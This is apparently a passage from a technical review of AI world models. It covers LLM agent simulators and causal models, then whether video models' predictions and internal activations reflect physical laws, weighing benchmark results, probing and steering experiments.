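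Small errors could still accumulate over a long episode. To check, Li and colleagues had agents complete whole tasks inside the fine-tuned simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' ordinary success rate. The ratio averaged 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science and 0.92 for text adventures, but only 0.67 for shopping, where the simulator has to generate its own search results. When the simulator was given real search results at the start, GPT-4o's shopping ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

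The simulator had learned from episodes played by GPT-4o and was less reliable for agents that behaved differently. In the science tasks, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o-mini was 0.49 when the training episodes came from GPT-4o alone and 0.81 when they came from four different agents. The taxi networks trained on efficient routes had a similar weakness.

The simulator also helped agents choose actions. In the shopping environment, buying ends the episode, so an agent can't undo a bad purchase. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the purchase first and continue shopping if the simulator predicted failure. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%, though more checks did not always help.

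These simulators learned from recorded episodes, but the records are unusually good evidence about causes. GPT-4o chose its actions from text that the simulator also receives, so no hidden factor influenced both the action and the result. The results that follow an action in these records are therefore its effects.

### Adding an explicit causal model

That no longer holds when whoever chose the actions knew something the records omit. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove that the best predictor learned from such records makes an avoidable error whenever an agent intervenes. Under squared error, the extra error is the square of the gap between the observational and interventional averages. In the barometer example, a predictor that learned P(storm | reads low) = 0.8 would be off by 0.35 after someone pushed the needle to low, which adds about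 0.12 to its squared error.

In an artificial system, Song and Cai increased the influence of a hidden common cause from zero to its maximum. The squared error of a predictor trained on observations rose from 0.04 to 16.3, while the error of a predictor with the true causal graph stayed at 0.04.

CausalCompose searches an agent's records for actions in one part of a system that repeatedly precede changes in another, with a consistent direction and delay. It uses the resulting graph to check whether a proposed action's prerequisites are met and what the action would affect. On simulated customer service for a shop, agents with CausalCompose completed 55% of tasks, compared with 33% for agents with a purely sequential world model and 38% for agents with no world model. On household tasks, the figures were 50%, 37% and 42%.

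Agents given the true graph without the rest of the method completed only 52% of the shop tasks and 43% of the household ones. In a separate customer service test, reminding these agents of their current goal raised their success rate from 45% to 75% with the graph unchanged. An explicit causal model seems to help most when the agent can use it to identify which actions it can take next.

Song and Cai describe most of these comparisons as diagnostic rather than precise. There were only 134 household tasks, so chance could easily explain a seven-point difference between CausalCompose and the true graph. CausalCompose also combines a graph with new prompts and checks on actions, which makes it hard to tell how much the causal information contributed.

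### A causal model in the notes or in the weights

An agent that repairs an ACED world has learned causal facts that were not in its training text, since a program assigned the roles at random. It worked them out during the investigation and may have kept them mainly in writing. On each turn, the agent sees only the latest result and its own notes, so it can recover earlier findings only from those notes or from stored data that it can analyse with code. When Chen and colleagues showed agents the full history instead, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 4% to 19%, but Sol's didn't change. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the gains came from the text that the agents could consult. The agents' more general ability to choose experiments and interpret them came from training.

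Li and colleagues' fine-tuned simulators, by contrast, store rules about their environments in their weights. Those rules carried over to household layouts and room types absent from the training episodes. But the models learned many of them during fine-tuning, so the near-perfect scores show that a network can store such rules without establishing which ones it acquired in pretraining. Li and colleagues write that language models have "internal latent dynamics", but their evidence comes entirely from the models' outputs.

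The difference matters to researchers who want to read causal variables out of activations. Before the first experiment, no probe could find in Astra's activations that irrigation is the control that raises yield in this greenhouse. Once the agent has written "more irrigation raises yield" in its notes, a probe might decode that fact, but it might only be detecting the sentence. If a Python script compared all 25 controls, the network may never have processed some of the results.

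Edits are also harder to interpret. If researchers change the activations so that irrigation appears harmful, the note still contains the opposite claim. The network can reread it at the next step and undo the edit, much as Othello-GPT's later layers partly restored a flipped disc. Editing the note would be a more direct test. If the agent's recommendation changed to match, researchers would know that the agent relies on its notes, but not which internal variables it uses when it reads them.

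Because ACED assigns roles at random, it could also support a stricter test of the network. The same control can be a lever in one world and useless in another, so a probe that had only learned names would fail in new worlds. If a probe identified the levers in new worlds from experimental results, before the agent had written any conclusion, that would be evidence that the network computes causal roles internally. Researchers would then have to edit the internal variable the probe had found and check that the agent's choices changed accordingly. Outsiders can run this test only on open-weight models. These rarely repair ACED's systems, so Qwen3.8-27B with the full history is probably the best current candidate.

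## Video models: do their predictions obey physics?

Unlike an agent working on an ACED greenhouse, which can write down what it has learned and reread it later, a video model has no notes. Any knowledge of how objects fall, float and collide must be in its weights or in the frames it has just received. Researchers can test this knowledge without inspecting the model's internals, either by showing it an impossible event and measuring its prediction error, or by having it generate a continuation and checking whether the motion is physically correct.

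### Surprise at impossible events

The first method, the violation-of-expectation test, comes from developmental psychology. An infant watches two similar scenes, one of them impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to keep existing.

With a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, ran the test on V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns by filling in masked parts of clips. V-JEPA doesn't predict the missing pixels. It predicts the activations that its own encoder would produce for them. In the test, it receives the first frames of a clip and predicts the activations for later ones:

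surprise = average |predicted activations − actual activations|.

The model passes on a pair of clips if the impossible one has the higher surprise, so guessing would give 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on a set of simple animated scenes called IntPhys, 66% on a second set, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel-lab. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance, and a model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did only slightly better. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still exceeded 70% on every property tested.

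The results varied a lot by property. On GRASP, a version of V-JEPA scored 98% on tests of whether objects need support, compared with 58% for untrained networks, but it showed no significant gain on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training footage, and that the model's window of three or four seconds is too short. They also chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each property, so these figures are upper estimates.

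*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it, and the ball either continues straight or changes course. Continuing straight is normal without the brick and impossible with it, so a model can't succeed by always rating one kind of motion as implausible.

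V-JEPA fell to 54% on this test. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored highest among the models at 57.5%, while people scored 96%. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes trained on the activations of several video models also reached only about 55% to 68%, so the surprise measure is not the only reason for the low scores.

Prediction error can also rise for reasons unrelated to physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used rendered videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the ball stopped in both settings, although stopping is impossible only over the gap. Taken alone, the gap results would suggest that the model has learned to predict that unsupported objects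 fall, while the platform results would suggest that it has learned to predict that balls fall through solid surfaces. It is more likely that the model finds sudden stops harder to predict.

Hristov and colleagues also tried to classify single clips with a fixed cut-off for surprise, but this flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible. In other videos, repeating one frame for a whole clip raised the error of a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, even though nothing happens in such a clip. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error.

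A model that relied only on a preference for one kind of motion would score 50% in the four-video design, since it would be right in one setting and wrong in the other. The original IntPhys uses that design too, so this bias can't explain V-JEPA's 98%. But the bias makes surprise on a single clip, or on an unbalanced set of clips, very hard to interpret.

A model can also pass because its error rose somewhere other than at the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared the error over the whole clip with the error at the time and place of the violation. On tests of continuous motion, a V-JEPA model trained on video from infants' head cameras scored about 80% by the whole-clip measure but 54% when only the error at the violation counted. For a larger model trained on ordinary video, the same change raised the score from about 68% to 73%.

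### Imitating the nearest example

A surprise score shows only which of two given outcomes a model predicted less well, whereas a video generator has to produce the outcome itself. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained generators from scratch on a simulated two-dimensional world, so they knew exactly what the training videos contained. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling along a curve. The generators received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and produced the rest.

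Within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, the predictions were nearly perfect. For constant motion, the largest of the main models had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the videos. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. Neither a hundred times more training data nor a larger network reliably reduced this error.

When Kang and colleagues trained a generator only on very slow and very fast balls and then showed it one of medium speed, the ball tended to wrongly speed up or slow down until it resembled a training example. With a narrower gap between the slow and fast examples, the generator mostly kept the right speed. In another experiment, all the training balls moved fast, some to the left and others to the right. A slow ball moving right then sometimes turned round. Kang and colleagues suggest that the generator treated the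 leftward videos as the closest match, although the slow ball's velocity was nearer to those of the fast balls moving right.

To find out what counts as similar, the team trained generators on red balls and blue squares, then showed them a blue ball, which turned into a square. Across 1,400 such tests of colour against shape, the object always kept its colour and changed its shape. Tests of other pairs of properties showed that colour was the most likely to be preserved, followed by size, speed and shape. "Blue things are squares" and "things keep their shape" both fit every training video, so the data didn't determine which rule the network would learn. A person would choose the second rule because of experience with other objects, which these networks didn't have.

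Kang and colleagues found that more varied training helped in a different task. In each video, four of eight kinds of object, such as bars, jars and balls, fell and collided with a red ball. When training covered six of the 70 possible combinations, people judged 67% of the generated videos of new combinations physically abnormal. When it covered 60, they judged 10% abnormal. Large commercial generators train on far more varied footage than any of these networks, so they have seen a much wider range of cases, and it is harder to tell when a test falls outside that range.

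### What current generators produce

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for broad ability. The researchers gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a written instruction for each of 62 varied tasks, with no extra training, and judged twelve videos per task. Veo 3 could generate plausible videos of burning, floating, bouncing and air resistance. It could also outline objects and solve mazes. It solved 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about half a year earlier.

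The evidence on physics is the weakest part of that case. Wiedemer and colleagues systematically measured performance on seven tasks, none of them about physics. Veo's interface also uses a language model to rewrite each instruction. For mazes and two other tasks, the team checked that a language model alone couldn't reliably find the solution. They report no such check for the physics examples, where the language model might have added to the instruction that the object floats.

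In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) had 459 people rate videos that eight generators made from 250 prompts covering 13 physical laws. Veo 3.1 and the open model Wan2.2 tied for first with 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. Veo did better on fluids (3.65) than on solid objects (3.12). Each prompt states the expected outcome, for example that a ball reaches the edge of a table and falls off. The ratings therefore measure how well a generator depicts a described event, which is easier than predicting it.

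### Resemblance to a real clip

One way to test a video model's predictions is to film an experiment, give the model the beginning and compare its continuation with the rest of the footage. Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark, does this for 66 experiments. Three of its measures compare where, when and how much the two videos change, and a fourth compares their pixels. It then adjusts the result for how closely two real takes of the same experiment match.

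Resemblance can be misleading even when the film is perfect. Suppose a real pendulum's position is cos ωt, and one generator produces a pendulum with the right swing and period that runs a quarter of a cycle late. Its average squared error in position is

average of (cos ωt − sin ωt)² = 1.

A second generator produces a pendulum that hangs motionless in the middle. Its error is the average of cos² ωt, which is only 0.5. The motionless pendulum therefore has the lower error, although only the first generator's pendulum swings as a pendulum should.

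The test videos also have faults. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear prompts for 69 of the benchmark's 198 videos, and movement unrelated to the physical effect, such as a rotating apparatus, in 59. They corrected these faults and changed the scoring so that every video counts equally. The rankings of six generators before and after these changes had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.46, which corresponds to about four of the 15 pairs of generators swapping order. Lin and colleagues make the more basic objection that the method assumes a single correct continuation. Many scenes have several possible continuations because the opening frames don't fix every detail.

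The newest commercial video generators do badly on a benchmark that compares events instead of pixels. *AxE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to list the events in 1,103 recordings, mostly of people handling objects, and in the generated versions. Wan 3.0 had the highest score for matching events, 13.01 out of 100, and Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5 scored just over 12. When Xu and colleagues changed the action or the setting, even the steadiest model's scores often changed greatly. But an event counts as a match only if it overlaps enough in time with the real one, so a hand that picks up the right cup two seconds late can count as a failure even though it breaks no physical law.

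### Measuring the motion instead

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids reference clips by measuring quantities that a physical law relates. For example, a ball thrown at 45° with speed v that lands at its starting height travels a horizontal distance of v²/g and rises to a height of v²/4g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The height is a quarter of the distance at any speed, and software can check that ratio in pixels without knowing the video's scale. The benchmark has 40 such tasks, covering mechanics, light, liquids, melting, magnetism and more. Each generator receives an image and a description of the experiment.

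For most tasks, an error e becomes a score of 1/(1 + |e|/a), where a sets how quickly the score drops. A video's total score is 85% physics and 15% visual consistency, but the physics part counts as zero if consistency is too low. Of eight generators, Seedance 2.5 had the highest average, 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89, though scores varied enormously between tasks.

| Task | What should happen | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Lowest of eight |
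|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels | The liquid settles at one level | 97 | 98 | 93 |
| Pendulums of different mass | Their periods are equal | 80 | 73 | 19 |
| Light on a mirror | It leaves at the angle at which it arrived | 96 | 50 | 0 |
| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 30 | 26 | 18 |
| Collision of equal masses | Total momentum is unchanged | 25 | 26 | 5 |
| Melting ice with a stone inside | The water level drops once the stone sinks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

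Connected vessels are probably easy because a single picture of the final state is enough. Free fall is harder because it depends on exact timing. Every free-fall video was consistent enough for its physics to count, but the average score was only about 27 because the balls fell with the wrong acceleration.

Some low scores reflect a failure to show the experiment at all, since only 57% of videos for the ten hardest tasks passed the consistency check. The measurements seem sound for clean animations, because those that obeyed the laws scored 97.5 on average. Their accuracy is less certain for generated videos. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of videos for the same task, their physics scores agreed with a person's ranking 52% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 57% of the time.

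### A lamp in an earthquake

A low score on such a test could mean that a generator hasn't learned the law, or that it has misjudged the situation it is meant to continue. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, separate these possibilities using a lamp that hangs from a shaking ceiling. The lamp's angle θ from the vertical follows

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ, with ω² = g/L.

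θ′ is the rate at which the angle changes, and θ″ is the angle's acceleration. L is the lamp's effective length, which sets its natural frequency, ω, and ζ is a small amount of damping. On the right-hand side of the equation, u″ is the ceiling's sideways acceleration. Its term has a minus sign because the lamp lags to the left when the ceiling jerks to the right.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned six pretrained video generators, including Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, by training small added modules on 5,206 simulated videos of lamps in earthquakes. The training error measured the difference between the generated and true footage and included no equation of motion. Each generator received the first frame, the ceiling's movement and numbers specifying the lamp's length. It then produced twelve seconds of video in two-second pieces, continuing each time from its own previous piece. On 400 new cases,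 Wan2.2's average sideways error was 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of a pixel.

A small error doesn't establish which laws the motion obeys, so the team tested three aspects of the equation in order of difficulty.

1. Resonance. For small swings, sin θ is nearly θ and the equation becomes linear. The lamp then swings most when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency, and hardly responds to much faster shaking. All six generators reproduced this.
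2. The arc. A lamp on a rigid rod has to rise at both ends of its swing. Five generators made it rise by about the right amount, and SANA-Video 2.0 did not.
3. The lengthening of the period. Since sin θ is smaller than θ, gravity pulls the lamp back less strongly in wide swings than the linear equation predicts. The period grows roughly as T₀(1 + θ₀²/16), where T₀ is the period of a tiny swing and θ₀ is the widest angle in radians. A lamp with an effective length of one metre takes about 2.01 seconds per swing at 10° and 2.15 seconds at 60°. The same five generators reproduced the lengthening.

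The third result is the most surprising, because the effect contributed only 0.74% as much squared movement to the training videos as the swing itself. A generator that ignored it would have had almost the same training error. To test for it, the researchers released the lamp with the ceiling still, so nothing in the input set the period. They gave the generators two seconds of a true swing that ended at the release position. The generators might have copied the period from that footage, so the researchers also tried footage of an artificial swing whose period didn't depend on its width. Most of the lengthening of the period in wider swings remained.

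### Changing the earthquake halfway

The team also intervened on the shaking. Six seconds into a video, they halved it, stopped it or switched it to a different pattern, then compared the resulting change in the lamp's motion with the change that the equation predicts. By their criterion, Wan, the most accurate generator overall, followed 60 of the 63 edits, four others followed between 53 and 63, and SANA followed 27. A generator that ignored the edit and replayed a familiar video would have failed every one. This is good evidence that the system as a whole correctly predicts the effects of this kind of intervention, though it doesn't identify the internal variables responsible.

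In training, the numbers given for the lamp's length always matched the lamp in the picture. When Li and colleagues created another conflict by supplying wrong numbers, the generators still swung the lamp at a rate that fit its appearance. In scenes with two or three lamps of different lengths, the better generators swung each lamp at its own rate, although every training video had shown a single lamp.

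Wan and two other models also extrapolated to lamps shorter and longer than any in training. In every test, the short lamps swung as if shorter than any in training, and the long lamps as if longer. With Kang and colleagues' generators, the lamps would probably have swung as if they had the nearest length seen in training.

### Knowing a law and knowing the state

The generators did much worse when they started from a single frame. Hunyuan had the second-lowest position error of the six, but when its starting frame showed a lamp held out at 60°, the lamp stayed there. When Hunyuan was instead given two seconds of real swinging that ended in the same position, it made the lamp swing, with the longer period that a wide swing should have. Only Wan produced this longer period from a single frame, and only in three of four sets of runs.

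The equation explains why the extra footage helps. Predicting a pendulum's motion requires its position and speed, but a single frame shows only its position. The training videos all began with the lamp at rest, so a generator could treat the starting speed as zero, but it had to do so for a position in which it had no examples of a lamp at rest. Near the usual hanging position, all six generators made the lamp swing in almost every test. Hunyuan could therefore reproduce the law but failed to infer the lamp's state from an unfamiliar picture.

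Many physics benchmarks, including *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, start from a single image. A written prompt can supply part of what the image leaves out, but some of the failures these benchmarks record may still be errors about the starting state. Errors about the state also build up during a long video. When the researchers replaced a generator's previous two seconds of output with true footage, the sideways error in later pieces fell by 61% to 76%.

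Brief events remained difficult. Li and colleagues trained another version of Wan on lamps, double pendulums and blocks that rock on the floor. A block should suddenly lose speed when it hits the floor, but in the generated videos the loss was only 31% of the true amount. It stayed below half even when the model was given true footage of the preceding seconds. V-JEPA's weak results on collisions and the low collision scores in Gao and colleagues' benchmark may have a similar cause, since a collision takes up only one or two frames, while gravity acts in every frame of a swing.

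### What came from pretraining

All of these successes came after fine-tuning. Before it, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most didn't even preserve the lamp's shape. The test may understate what they had learned in pretraining, because small, plain videos of a lamp on a black background are unlike most of their training footage. Still, the experiment is much better evidence of what such networks can learn from video than of what these had already learned before fine-tuning.

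The researchers also trained two networks on the lamp videos without a pretrained generator. On cases similar to the training videos, these networks had about half of Wan's error. Given two seconds of motion, they too reproduced the lengthening of the period, so the lamp videos were enough for a network to learn that law.

The pretrained generators did better in unfamiliar situations. When the scene contained three lamps, the two new networks merged them into one in the centre, while all six pretrained generators kept them separate. The new networks also lost the lamp's shape when they started from a single frame at a wide angle. One generalised to new lengths in fewer than half of the tests and the other in about half, while Wan did so in all of them. Pretraining seems to have provided a general ability to keep track of objects, which fine-tuning could combine with the law of the pendulum.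 However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because one of the new networks was a much smaller version of Wan and the other had a different design.

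## Video models: physical quantities inside the network

A video generator that shows a hanging lamp swinging at the right rate must compute something that depends on the lamp's length, but its videos don't show whether any of its activations represent length, speed or direction. Researchers have looked for such variables by probing and editing activations. Encoders are the simplest video networks to study because they turn a clip into activations in a single pass, while a generator runs its network dozens of times to produce one video.

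### A third of the way through the layers

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, an encoder that learns by restoring hidden pixels. One set of probes classified IntPhys clips as possible or impossible. The possible and impossible versions of a scene differ at a single frame, where, for example, a cube turns into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers and rose abruptly to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output. Accuracy jumped similarly in the largest VideoMAE-v2 model, but not reliably in the smaller ones.

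To study motion, the team simulated a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but they could reliably read its direction only at the depth where probes could also tell possible clips from impossible ones. Before that depth, information about direction was fragmentary and scattered across the frame. Deeper in the network, probes could read direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half.

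Probes that detected shuffled frames improved at the same depth, but probes that counted objects or classified still images did not. The layers at that depth probably combine information across time.

Joseph and colleagues also report that acceleration can be read from the network as early as velocity, and infer that the network doesn't derive one from the other. But their videos don't separate the two very well, because every accelerating ball started from rest. Its average speed was therefore exactly proportional to its acceleration, so a probe that detected speed would also have predicted acceleration.

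### Does the encoder contain a physics engine?

Joseph and colleagues argue that V-JEPA 2 does not work like a physics engine. A physics engine, like the one in a video game, stores a few numbers for each object, such as its position and velocity, and uses them in every calculation. In V-JEPA 2, they argue, direction occupies more than a few dimensions of the activations, and the judgement of whether an event is possible does not use it.

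To count the dimensions, the researchers trained a probe for direction, deleted the part of the activations it used, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this until the probes failed. They estimate that direction takes up roughly 40 to 50 dimensions at the depth where it appears, although two numbers, the sine and cosine of the angle, are enough to specify it. Changing the direction the network represented also required editing many dimensions. The researchers tried to make balls moving in all eight directions register as moving at 90°, and checked the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. Without an edit, this probe's reading was 83° from the target on average. Editing the parts of the activations used by up to five probes left the reading more than 50° away, while using 20 probes brought it to within 12°.

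The team then compared the dimensions that the direction probes used with those that the possibility probes used. The two sets were nearly at right angles and overlapped no more than random sets would. In layer 8 of the smallest V-JEPA 2 model, the direction probes used 136 of 1,024 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture, on average, 136/1,024, or 0.133, of any other subspace. The measured overlap was 0.129.

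The dimension count is good evidence against a compact code, although it includes every copy from which a probe can read the direction, whether or not later layers use that copy. The lack of overlap is much weaker evidence against reuse. Suppose an engine tracks a ball's position x and velocity v, and marks a clip as impossible when the ball's next position y is too far from the predicted one:

|y − (x + vΔt)| > threshold.

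This engine uses v in every judgement. But if impossible events are equally common for balls moving left and right, v alone doesn't predict the verdict, and a linear probe for the verdict would ignore it. The probes for v and for the verdict would then use unrelated dimensions even in a real physics engine. A better test would edit the network's activations along the v probe's direction halfway through a clip and check whether the network then treats the ball's true path as impossible.

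Blocking attention in these layers provides more direct evidence. Blocking attention to nearby moments lowered accuracy on possibility from 78% to 52%, but direction stayed fairly readable, with R² falling from 0.97 to 0.83. Blocking attention to patches close in both space and time lowered the R² for direction to 0.14, while accuracy on possibility was still 62%. Recognition of still images barely changed in either case. Both abilities depend on local attention, but each partly survives the block that most damages the other, which would be surprising if the model simply derived one from the other.

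### Running a generator backwards

The generators that researchers have probed work on a compressed version of a clip, which a separate encoder produces. To make a video, such a generator starts with pure noise at t = 0 and moves in small steps to a clean compressed video at t = 1:

z(t + Δt) = z(t) + Δt · v(z(t), t),

where z is the current state of the video and v is the change that the network predicts. A real clip hasn't come from this process, so there are no intermediate activations to probe. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* describes a way to reconstruct them by running the sampler backwards:

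z(t) ≈ z(t + Δt) − Δt · v(z(t + Δt), t + Δt).

The researchers converted each clip back to noise in 100 steps and fitted linear probes to the activations along the way. Halfway through, probes on the generator Wan-1.3B classified clips from IntPhys and InfLevel as possible or impossible with an average accuracy of 81%, compared with 71% for the better V-JEPA 2 model. Probes on the compressed clips themselves scored 50%, so the generator's processing made the difference detectable by a linear probe. On videos from Kang and colleagues' simulator, probes on three generators recovered a ball's initial position almost perfectly. The R² for its initial velocity was 0.88 for Wan and at least 0.99 for the other two.

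When the noise was recovered in 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy at judging whether clips were physically possible fell from 82% to 57%, even though the noise still reproduced the original clip with only mild loss of quality. The researchers conclude that the physical information lies along the exact path that the generator would follow. Repeated passes through the network may also accumulate information about how well a clip fits the training footage, which would separate ordinary clips from odd ones without any representation of physics.

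They also added noise to the output of one layer at a time throughout generation, and used the probes to score the resulting video for plausibility. In Wan, the probes had been most accurate around layer 22 of 30, but noise reduced the plausibility score most in layers 3 to 5. In a second generator, LTX, noise did more harm in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, where the probes were most accurate. Some of this is unsurprising, because noise in an early layer passes through all the later ones. The experiment shows that probe accuracy at a layer is a poor guide to that layer's influence, but it can't show which information the noise destroyed.

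### Gravity at the ball

A probe for a measured quantity is easier to interpret than one that separates possible from impossible clips, because those clips may differ in many ways. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, simulated balls that rolled, collided or flew through the air under different strengths of gravity. They added noise to the compressed clips, ran three larger generators on the noisy clips for a single step, and compared probes on each generator's activations with the same kind of probe on its input.

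Gravity gives the clearest result, since no single frame reveals it. Probes on Wan 2.1's activations predicted it with an R² of 0.92, 0.65 higher than from the input. For the speed of a rolling ball, the R² was 0.98 but only 0.14 higher than from the input, so much of the probes' accuracy on velocity may come from information already in the clip. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the videos, the probes' R² fell to about zero.

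The information was concentrated around the ball. The patches there, covering 1% to 2% of the clip, gave better predictions than all the patches together, and equally large areas elsewhere did much worse. Joseph and colleagues found that information about direction is spread across the frame in encoders, so generators may organise motion around objects more than encoders do.

Kneifl and colleagues then tried the probes on new scenes, with a soda can instead of a ball, a different floor, a new camera angle or more balls. The probes mostly failed without adjustment because the scale of their output had changed. After the team corrected the scale using ten clips from each new scene, the median R² was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora 2.0. Open-Sora's median had been 0.84 on the original scenes, so a good score on those scenes did not guarantee that the encoding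 would generalize to new ones.

### Pushing a ball to the right

Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the generators use the information that the probes read by trying to change the direction of a rolling ball. The prompt allowed the ball to leave the frame on either side. The team chose 52 random starting points from which the ball rolled left, then pushed one layer's activations towards the probe's direction for "right" during the first quarter of the denoising steps. For comparison, they wrote "right" in the prompt instead, or reversed the push. Tracking software classified the ball's motion.

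| Generator | Pushed right: ball rolls right | Prompt says right: ball rolls right | Reversed push: ball rolls right | Reversed push: ball still clearly rolls left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 2% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

The edit worked better than the prompt in every generator, and the reversed push never sent a ball to the right. This is good evidence that the edited activations affect the direction of motion. But the edit was not very precise. A reversed push should not have affected a ball already rolling left, but in 23% to 67% of cases the software no longer detected clear leftward motion. Those clips had ambiguous or vertical motion, or tracks too damaged to classify.

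The edit also contained a separate vector for every place and moment in the clip. When Kneifl and colleagues averaged these into a single vector for "right", the video broke down before the ball changed course. In the clips used to fit the probe, every ball started near the centre, so balls rolling right ended up on the right-hand side. The edit may therefore work by making the generator more likely to draw a ball there, rather than by setting a variable for direction. Starting the ball near one edge would help separate the two explanations. The team could not yet steer any other quantity.

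A steering result means much less if the only evidence for it is the probe that supplied the edit. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, fitted a probe for impossibility to layer 5 of a small VideoMAE model. Alam then added a multiple of the probe's own weights, αw/‖w‖, to the activations h. This changes the probe's score from w·h + b to

w·h + b + α‖w‖.

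A large enough α will make the probe classify any clip as impossible with near certainty, or as possible if α is negative. This would happen even with a probe trained on random labels. Edits in layers 6 to 11 can't reach a probe at layer 5, so their lack of effect isn't evidence for Alam's interpretation that the physics is localised earlier. The model also produced no video in these experiments, so they don't show whether the edit changed anything beyond the probe's output.

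### How a plausible path can lose

Video generators often break physical laws even though probes can read physical quantities from their activations. In *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced how this can happen in Wan2.1-1.3B, using a prompt about a basketball that falls and bounces. In the first five of 50 denoising steps, each frame has several candidate positions for the ball. Attention between frames then helps select one candidate in each frame.

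This attention favours patches at similar positions, because the position code weakens attention between distant patches. In one failed run, the ball stopped in mid-air. At step 2, the leading candidate for the ball's position in one frame was low, where a falling ball could plausibly be. By step 3, the ball's position in an earlier frame had settled higher up, and the high candidate in the later frame overtook the low one, scoring 0.33 to 0.21 on the researchers' measure of agreement between frames.

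The study also shows why a visible pattern is weak evidence that the model uses it. Many attention heads clearly traced the ball's path, but removing some of them wrecked the path while removing others left it almost unchanged. Weakening the effect of distance improved the videos. Fine-tuning with this change scored 42% on a benchmark of physical common sense, compared with 36% for ordinary fine-tuning and 29% for the original model.

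### Unused knowledge or a capable probe

The generator may have correct information but fail to use it, which would explain the gap between activations and videos. The basketball that lost its low position is an example, though the detailed evidence comes from a few runs with one prompt. Alternatively, the probe could be computing the quantity itself, which is also a concern with Othello-GPT's nonlinear probe.

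Results for plausibility vary so much with the type of probe that the second explanation must be right in some cases. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, tested pairs of similar clips, one possible and one impossible, and counted a pair only if the probe classified both correctly. On V-JEPA's activations, linear probes got 47.5% of pairs right, small multi-layer networks 88%, and probes with their own attention across the clip 95%. Guessing independently on each clip would get 25%. The attention probes may have done much of the comparison between frames themselves. The generator LTX-Video scored below the encoders with these probes, whereas *The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports that generators do better. The ranking of generators and encoders evidently depends on how researchers read the activations.

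Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, tried to use this information. They trained a small network to predict, from a generator's activations, whether people would rate its video as physically plausible. Given one plausible and one implausible video, the network ranked them correctly only about two-thirds of the time. With CogVideoX-5B, they adjusted the video during generation to raise the predicted rating and dropped the weakest of four attempts, which increased the score on a physics benchmark from 0.363 to 0.496. Dropping attempts without the adjustment had almost no effect. With Wan 2.1, dropping attempts improved the score, but the adjustment added nothing further.

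The improvement in CogVideoX-5B shows that its activations contain useful information that ordinary generation doesn't fully use. But the small network was trained on 1,736 videos with human ratings, so part of the knowledge came from the raters.

Several controls can limit how much of a result comes from the probe rather than the network. One is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, as was done with Othello-GPT. Another is to run it on the raw input, which shows what the network added. Researchers can also shuffle the labels to test whether the probe can fit anything, or shuffle the frames to test whether it relies on appearance. Kneifl and colleagues used the input and shuffled-label controls, and Punzo and colleagues used random labels and disrupted the frame order.

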